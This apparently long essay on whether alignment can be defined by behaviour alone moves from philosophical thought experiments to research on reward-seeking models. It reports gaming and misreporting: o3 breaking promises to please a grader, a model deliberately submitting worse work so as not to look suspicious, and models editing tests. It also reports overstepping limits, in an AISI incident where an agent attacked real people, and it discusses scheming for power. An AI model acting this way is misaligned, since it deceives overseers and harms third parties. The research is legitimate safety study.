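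To find the missing part, we need examples that lack fewer things than the lookup table does. Block describes a robot whose computer contains a theory of one person's psychology. If someone asks the robot who its favorite philosopher is, the computer works out that this person would say "Heraclitus", and the robot makes that sound. Block then replaces the computer with a tiny man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual containing the theory. The man can deduce which sound to make without understanding the question or the answer. Block suspects that such a robot simulates the person's thoughts without thinking them.

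A similar robot could use a theory of the reference agent to work out what the agent would do after each history, rather than look up a stored response. If this robot still seems unaligned, the table's lack of reasoning can't be the whole problem, and its lack of goals becomes a more plausible explanation. If the robot seems aligned, perhaps the table lacked only reasoning.

The test isn't perfect, because the theory has to describe the agent's goals. If someone changed "wants to protect account holders" to "wants to rob them" in the theory, the robot would start robbing people, so the description does much of what a goal does. Block denies that his own robot thinks because its states don't cause one another the way a thinker's mental states do.

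To test whether origin matters, suppose an exact copy of the reference agent came together by accident. It would have goals and the ability to reason, but no makers. If this copy would be aligned, alignment doesn't require the right kind of history.

Even a conclusive argument that the table isn't aligned might not give anyone a reason to prefer an aligned AI. Block considers the complaint that a system unlike us might lack intelligence but have "shmintelligence", and that nobody can say which is superior. He replies that his machine's fault is its simple processing, not its difference from people. Someone could make the same complaint about alignment by calling the table "shmaligned", meaning that it responds in every situation as an aligned agent would. Block's reply is weaker here, because a city that wanted a machine to run its electricity grid might not care whether the machine was aligned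 or shmaligned.

### What the debate about dispositions teaches

The dispositional view defines alignment by what a system would do. Other philosophers have tried to define goals in the same way. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) argues that these philosophers met the same problems as those who tried to define dispositions.

The theory he examines became popular from the 1940s onward, partly because of machines such as thermostats and heat-seeking missiles. According to this theory, a system is directed at an outcome if its behavior is plastic and persistent. Plastic behavior reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Persistent behavior corrects for disturbances, inside or outside the system, that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon shows both when it finds prey from anywhere in a field and changes course as the prey runs.

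But some goals are never reached. A cat may crouch all day in front of an empty mousehole, and its crouching doesn't show whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird. An obvious solution is to say that the cat is after a mouse if it would have caught one that appeared. Philosophers defined dispositions in a similar way, for example by saying that a wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. Both definitions have three kinds of counterexample:

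| | With a disposition | With a goal |
|---|---|---|
| A fink removes the property just as it would have shown itself | A device cuts the power whenever a conductor touches a live wire | As the mouse appears, the cat's owner offers it salmon, and it loses interest in the mouse |
| An antidote leaves the property alone but blocks its effect | Boron rods prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium | Strange shadows confuse a bird of prey, so it fails to kill |
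| A mimicker produces the effect without the property | A man who hates the sound of styrofoam tears up a tough dish when someone strikes it | A bird that wants to kill always wounds instead, as if that were its aim |

The philosopher David Lewis tried to handle finks by requiring that the object keep the internal property behind the disposition for long enough. This excludes the device that cuts the power, but not the boron rods, which don't change the uranium. One could also require that there be no obstacles, but nobody could list them all. If an obstacle is just anything that prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would happen unless something stopped it.

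Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that every such definition fails. He suggests reversing the order of explanation, so that the cat would chase a mouse because it has the goal of catching one. Facts about what the cat would do are then evidence of its goal but don't constitute it.

These problems are less serious for a view that uses the complete policy. A definition based on one conditional has to specify the circumstances in which the cat would catch the mouse. A complete policy covers the cases with and without salmon, and the dispositional view requires an acceptable response in both, so it doesn't need a clause about ideal conditions.

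Interference with the machine itself is harder for the dispositional view to handle. Suppose a guard device rewrites a hostile AI's goal just as the AI is about to steal, or a filter blocks all its orders to transfer money. Philosophers call the first device a fink and the second an antidote. In either case, the AI and the device together never steal. The dispositional view can count the combination as aligned and the AI by itself as misaligned, but only after someone has decided whether the device is part of the system.

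The table resembles a mimicker, but its responses come from its own entries, whereas someone else tears the styrofoam dish. The table therefore really is disposed to respond well. The two-way radio that Block compared with his machine is more like the dish, since someone else supplies its replies. If the table mimics anything, it mimics having the goal of helping people.

In his book *Teleology* (2024), Tugby asks whether goals determine what a system would do or the other way around. He argues that facts about what it would do shouldn't "hang on air", so something has to make them true. For a dog pawing at the closed door of a cave, that may well be the dog's goal of getting out. The explanation is simpler for the table, which would refuse to break into the account because it holds "Refuse" under that history. Tugby's argument therefore supports Wentworth's claim that goals come before behavior,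 at least in systems that have goals, but good behavior can also have another basis, as it does in the table.

In *Teleology*, a review of Tugby's book, Bird (2025) doubts that goals always come from a system's own dispositions. He describes a thermostat whose dial markings have slipped, so that it heats the room to 18°C when a user sets it to 20. A second thermostat of the same design has correctly placed markings, and its user sets it to 18. The thermostats have the same dispositions and produce the same temperature, but only the second achieves its goal. Bird thinks thermostats plausibly get their goals from the people who design and use them. He adds that ordinary physical properties and laws of nature might explain everything Tugby explains by irreducible powers.

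The same thing could happen to the four-button machine. If someone swaps the labels for "Summarize" and "Shut down", its policy stays the same, but a user who tries to stop it now gets a summary. So alignment also depends on what people mean by each input and what they want in return, which the policy leaves out. But these are human goals, and the machine doesn't need any of its own to meet them.

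### After a fault inside the machine

A policy also doesn't specify how a system would behave if something inside it changed. In the small table, 13 entries give the response to a break-in request that comes before any shutdown order, and in all of them the response is "Refuse". A fault in one of these entries changes one response, but a fault that reversed the reference agent's goal of protecting account holders could change all 13.

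Suppose each of the 13 entries has an independent 1% chance of going bad in a year, and the agent's goal also has a 1% chance:

- The chance that the table has at least one bad response is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%, but there will usually be only one.
- The chance that the agent has a bad response is 1%, but then all 13 will be bad.

Both machines average 0.13 bad responses, so a single break-in request at the end of the year is equally likely to succeed with either. The altered agent's fault is easier to find, because one test would expose it, whereas if one of the table's 13 entries were bad, a tester who tried one at random would have only a 1 in 13 chance of finding it.

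Real systems may fall between these extremes. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls a system's goal-directedness "clean" if we can separate its goals from the abilities it uses to pursue them. Changing the contents of its "goal slot" would direct the same abilities at something else. In a "messy" system, goals, beliefs and skills are mixed in many local habits and impulses, so there may be no separate goal slot to change.

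He illustrates this with two men who apply for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals but enjoys the tasks. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better because Bob's distress will interfere with his work. If someone removed Bob's compassion, his skill at the job would change too.

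Carlsmith expects messy systems to be less robust because many of their habits work only in familiar conditions. Each rule in the aligned table applies to only one history, but the table has a rule for every history, so no new situation can make it misbehave. It is fragile only to changes in the rules themselves.

Persistence, as Tugby defines it, includes correcting for internal disturbances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a test for this. We change one part of a system in a way that would take the system out of its goal state if nothing else changed, and see whether the other parts change to restore that state. The small table fails because when one entry goes bad, the other 83 stay the same. But its makers could store three copies of each entry, 252 in all, and have the machine overwrite any copy that disagreed with the other two. The machine would then repair isolated faults without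 wanting anything, so resistance to damage is not a reliable sign of a goal.

We could also try to include internal changes in a larger table of dispositions, which would list what the machine would do after each history under each possible fault. If each of the small table's 84 entries has one alternative response and at most one entry goes bad, there are 85 conditions, including the one with no fault, so the larger table would need 85 × 84 = 7,140 conditionals. If any number of entries could go bad together, there would be 2⁸⁴ conditions.

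Besides size, another problem is that two systems with the same policy would have different lists. The table's list would mention faults in particular entries, and the agent's would mention changes to its goals. A definition of alignment that used these lists could therefore classify the two systems differently. Block expected some readers to object that a behaviorist who mentions internal states concedes too much. He welcomed the concession because he thought his machine refuted behaviorism even with it.

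A defender of the dispositional view can avoid this problem by treating resistance to internal damage as a separate virtue. Similarly, a bridge that would collapse if one bolt were removed may still be strong enough for every load today, though its owner should worry about the bolt.

### Why the responses hang together

The policy also can't explain why the small table's 13 refusals are all the same. In the reference agent, one goal explains all of them, but the table has a separate entry for each refusal, and no entry affects another. If the makers filled the table by running the agent, the agent's goal explains the pattern, but if the table came together by accident, the pattern is a coincidence.

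The full table has an entry for a user who asks why it refused. But the stored explanation would be false of the table, as are its claims to have thought about a question. Adding more such entries wouldn't help.

A list of conditionals about internal changes would do better. It might include, for example, that if the agent stopped wanting to protect account holders, it would make all 13 transfers. This captures much of what we mean when we say the goal explains the refusals. But that conditional refers to the goal, so it can't be part of a definition that leaves goals out. On Tugby's view, something would also have to make the conditionals true.

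Understanding an agent's goal has practical value even when every response is known. Suppose engineers want to build a second machine for a country with different banking laws. If they understood the first agent's goal and how it affected the agent's choices, they could give the new machine the same goal and a description of the new laws. They couldn't tell from the old table's entries which responses to change. This is a reason to study the first machine's goals, but not to count them as part of its alignment.

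### Credit for acting well

Ordinary words for actions often imply something about the actions' causes. Block points out that the same motions could be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. "Refuse" may be such a word, like "promise". If so, the table and the agent have the same policy only when we describe their outputs as characters and movements. The dispositional definition should therefore describe acceptable responses in the same way, or its wording will bring in motives.

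Credit for an action also depends on its causes. If a woman returns a lost wallet, we may want to know whether she would have done so if nobody had been watching, or if the wallet had contained ten times as much money. A complete policy would include the answer. But we may also want to know whether she returned it because she cared about the owner, and the policy may not determine that.

We could try to add this to the list as another conditional, that she would have kept the wallet if she hadn't cared. No such conditional is true of the table, since it doesn't care in the first place. As with explanation, the problem is that the list now includes a motive, so it no longer describes only behavior.

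The conditional can also be false even when the woman deserves credit. Suppose she has a strict sister who would have made her return the wallet if she had tried to keep it. Then she would have returned it even if she hadn't cared, so the conditional is false. But the sister never had to step in, and the woman still deserves credit for returning the wallet out of concern for its owner. The sister has the same effect as the boron rods, which block what would otherwise have happened. Credit depends on what actually moved the woman to act, and the conditional doesn't reliably show this. If calling an AI aligned is meant to give it this kind of credit, even a perfect policy is not enough to make it aligned.

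## What real AI systems show about predicting behavior from goals

Experiments can test whether working out a system's goals from a sample of its behavior helps someone predict the rest, but they can't show whether good goals are part of what alignment is. Showing that would require two systems that respond alike to every possible history and differ only in what they want, and nobody can observe a real system on more than a tiny share of its possible inputs.

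*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that shows why it is hard to predict behavior from goals. The agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. During training, a goal of getting the coin, a goal of going right and a mere habit of going right all predicted the same moves. An observer could have watched a million perfect runs without learning what the agent would do if the coin were on the left.

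### Giving o3 false beliefs about its grader

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The trained model might try to do what its users or developers want, or it might try to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically.

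Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, call the second tendency reward-seeking. In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They describe an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one style of programming and some other party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might like list comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression, while users like explicit loops.
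2. A language model expands the description into thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, about 4,600 for each party. The documents describe what the parties like but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't just copy an example.
3. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two parties have swapped preferences.
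4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses list comprehensions.

The first copy uses them in a share *R*₁ of its solutions, and the second in a share *R*₂. The gap *R*₁ − *R*₂ is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the users, and zero if it ignores both. Most comparisons instead use the difference in log-odds, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), because a style that is already very common can't rise by many percentage points. A rise from 98% to 99%, for example, roughly doubles the odds.

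The documents must describe both parties' tastes. In early trials they described only one party's, and the results were useless. One model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions. It started using them because it concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, so its aim was still to please the leadership.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't work either, because the model might not believe it or might realize it was being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Someone who saw only its answer would have thought it had the opposite aim.

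To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. On short tasks, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training, and this version did lean more toward users than the original model had. Still, a growing gap in the grader's favor is more reliable evidence that a model wants to please the grader than a gap alone.

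They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. For each version they made 36 altered copies, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew as training went on, whether the rival was the users, the leadership or European law. The gaps between those three rivals changed comparatively little, but they should have grown too if later versions had merely absorbed the documents better. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

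A liking for list comprehensions is harmless. The researchers suspected that the same aim would make the late version's honesty depend on its beliefs about the grader, so they wrote new documents in which either the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and the leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by using it. It broke the promise this often:

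| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, gave a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that an attributed goal can predict new choices. Records of how o3 wrote its loops don't show whether it would keep a promise, but the researchers predicted this correctly by supposing that o3 was trying to satisfy its grader.

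The evidence for an aim is the difference between the two copies, not how often either one broke its promise. The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so nearly all the change came from the copy that learned the grader rewarded honesty. With the early version, promise-breaking fell well below its starting rate after either set of documents, probably because both mentioned honesty so often.

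The result may also not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that failing to find the effect in a new model is hard to interpret, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. But their evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run, which is not enough to conclude that every model with similar training is trying to please a grader.

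Even for o3, the attributed goal is imprecise. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being modified before it can pursue another goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, since both kinds of model adjust to what the grader rewards. The two would behave differently once the grader had no more power over them, and people would badly want to predict their behavior in that case.

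The method alters the model and studies the altered copies, so it also provides evidence about behavior outside the original model's policy. It measures something like one of Block's conditionals for capacities: if o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it would keep its promise. Nobody could run the same experiment on the aligned table, because the table has no beliefs to change.

### What models write, what they do and what goes on inside

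Models such as o3 write out their reasoning before they act, which sometimes makes their aims easier to learn. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which a model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution. It had written that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reader who saw only the solution would have thought the model was honest and of average ability.

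But the relevant reasoning is often missing. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted to please the grader without writing about graders. Højmark and colleagues add that even when the reasoning is there, it often doesn't clearly match the action that follows.

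A model's view of what it ought to do can be just as misleading about what it will do. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected from the promise test, the late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its score probably depended on passing the tests, called its plan "explicit deception", and carried it out.

Anyone who read only the first step would have predicted that the model would be honest. The model seems to have known what its developers wanted but given it little weight, as a driver can sincerely call speeding dangerous and still speed. In another model, the parts that judge actions might have little influence on the parts that carry out tasks, much as one entry in a lookup table has no influence on another. A model's judgments are therefore evidence of how it will act only to the extent that its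 judgments and actions have matched before.

Bad conduct can also leave a model's aims unclear. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, sometimes with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during such a test on July 28, 2026. Some of the AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

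In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an attack that nobody had authorized. A model might do this because it doesn't care whom it harms, or because it cares but assumes that everyone it meets during a test is imaginary. Only the first kind of model would be likely to attack people it knew to be real.

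Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues summarize two findings from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of this activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers could use internal activity to tell whether an environment was easy or hard to cheat in, and this distinction grew during training.

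A classifier like this shows only that the information is present. Anthropic therefore also weakened the model's internal representation of the grader directly, a technique called steering. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping to cause the behavior, as an internal goal would. It is less clear whether the representation also pushes the model toward pleasing the grader, because a model with a different goal could also use information about the grader and do worse without it.

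### Stored tricks or general aims

Attributing a goal to a model helps people predict its behavior only if the goal applies beyond the situations that suggested it. If training gave a model a separate trick for each kind of task, as a lookup table has a separate entry for each history, knowing the tricks it had used so far would do little to help people predict the next one.

Højmark and colleagues tested this on two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Redwood had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks in which automatic tests alone determined the reward, and both learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. A model could do that out of a narrow habit, such as always telling the computer to skip a difficult test, or because it has a general aim of satisfying whatever scores its work. Only a model with the general aim would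 be expected to also switch from loops to list comprehensions after learning that the grader preferred them, because the invented documents did not mention editing tests.

On short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The gpt-oss-120b result is hard to explain as a memorized trick, while the Kimi K2.5 result is easier to explain that way. This difference fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. So although both models cheated, a goal could predict gpt-oss-120b's other choices much better than Kimi K2.5's.

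*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a general account of how training might produce one or the other. It treats an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. A simple pattern might be to grab trash whenever it appears in the middle of the picture. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions predicted to bring about some result, such as a high score.

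The trouble is that very different motivations can earn the same score:

| Motivation | Why it does well in training | What to expect once the AI is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | It aims at the score itself | Probably acts as though someone might still be scoring it |
| Scheming for a long-term aim, such as making paperclips | A good score keeps the AI in use, which serves the aim | Tries to gain lasting power |
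| A patchwork of narrower motives | Each motive suits some of the tasks | Depends on the pieces, and may look much like training |

A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), says the main reason to care which motivation an AI has is that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest "honest tests," in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An AI that wants to keep its influence should refuse, to avoid giving itself away. An AI that simply didn't want to do harm should also refuse, so a refusal rules out only the pure reward-seeker.

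Mallen and Shlegeris's definition of a motivation can fit any behavior, like the utility function that gives one point for whatever an agent does. By this definition, the aligned table has motivations, one for every entry. Mallen and Shlegeris can accept this because they use the word to model an AI's inputs and outputs and make no claim about its mechanisms. But only motivations that cover many histories help predict behavior.

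Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect broader motives. Each time training presents a task for which the AI has no habit, the AI can still do well if it has a broader motive and can work out what would satisfy it. Training then strengthens that motive. Language models learn general patterns of text in much the same way, because a pattern that helps with many passages receives many more updates than a memorized sentence that helps with one.

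How far a model can rely on narrow motives depends on how varied its training is. If developers calculate rewards in only a handful of ways, one motive for each could be enough to score well. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model in Anthropic's research that had a motive to cheat on programming tasks but behaved well in conversation. Someone who had seen it only in conversation would have attributed good aims to it and wrongly expected it not to cheat when programming.

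*Physics of RL* (2026) supports the link with variety mathematically, using a toy model to study when training will favor reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant, but enough variety can make up for a very rare start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on several models and training methods. Such measurements could help test whether variety has the same effect in real training. If it does, the systems that companies train most broadly will be the least like lookup tables, and attributing goals to them should become more useful, though the goals may not be the ones the companies intended.

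Models can also learn good general tendencies. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behavior, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. A model that had only stored good responses to the training scenarios would not have improved elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show whether the models came to care about people or learned that graders tend to reward kindness, because either would carry over to new areas.

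The order of training may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of one or more tasks and observed them in over 250 environments unlike those in training. The agents often pursued unintended goals, and the researchers say salient features help drive this. The coin-collecting agent is a simple case of an unintended goal. Knowing what an agent's makers rewarded isn't enough to predict what it will do.

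### Predicting behavior without mentioning goals

Goals are not the only way to predict what training will produce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics, which studies how traits spread among living things. Beam's developers wanted to know which behaviors would become common during reinforcement learning. They started from the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which it learns from examples. If a behavior appears in a fraction *π* of the model's attempts, and those attempts score *Ā* above average on a standardized scale, each batch of training strengthens the behavior by

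Δ*θ* = *κη* · *π* · *Ā*

where *κη* is a constant for the training method. Suppose attempts that show the behavior score *g* standard deviations higher than attempts that don't. The average includes the behavior's own attempts, so *Ā* is (1 − *π*)*g*, and the strengthening is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*)*g*. For a behavior that appears in half of all attempts this is 0.25*g*, and for one that appears in 1% it is 0.0099*g*. The common behavior therefore gets about 25 times as strong a push, although the grader likes both equally.

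The developers compared predicted and actual gains over 318 training runs. A behavior's starting frequency and its advantage in reward together predicted its later frequency better than its starting frequency did alone, and the calculation didn't refer to what the model wants.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to what goes on inside a model. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

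Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the level of the trait in one attempt, and *w* is how strongly training favors that attempt, scaled so that its average is 1. The covariance measures selection, and is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. The last term covers changes in the trait between steps. The researchers held the trait scores fixed, which removes the last term, and trained a model for 20 steps on school mathematics problems. They followed three internal features, which at the start correlated with high reward, low reward, and neither. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated which way it would move, but not how far or by what path.

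Training can strengthen a feature that doesn't contribute to the reward. If a model tends to be polite in the attempts in which it also gets the sums right, training can make it more polite, even if the grader checks only the sums. An observer who saw the model become more polite might infer that it was trying to be polite, when politeness had only occurred alongside correct arithmetic. Methods like these can therefore show when someone has mistakenly attributed a goal to a model.

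But they need a sample that contains the behavior. If nobody has seen a model steal a password, the best estimate of *π* from the sample is zero, and the formula predicts that training will not make the theft more likely. Attributing a goal to a model can at least warn researchers about behavior they haven't seen, as it did when a pattern in o3's programming style led them to test whether it would keep a promise. But this works only as long as the model keeps the goal. Mallen and Shlegeris's account leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own aims, which the follow-up post calls the most important omission. A model that thought hard about why it had been pleasing its grader might decide to stop.
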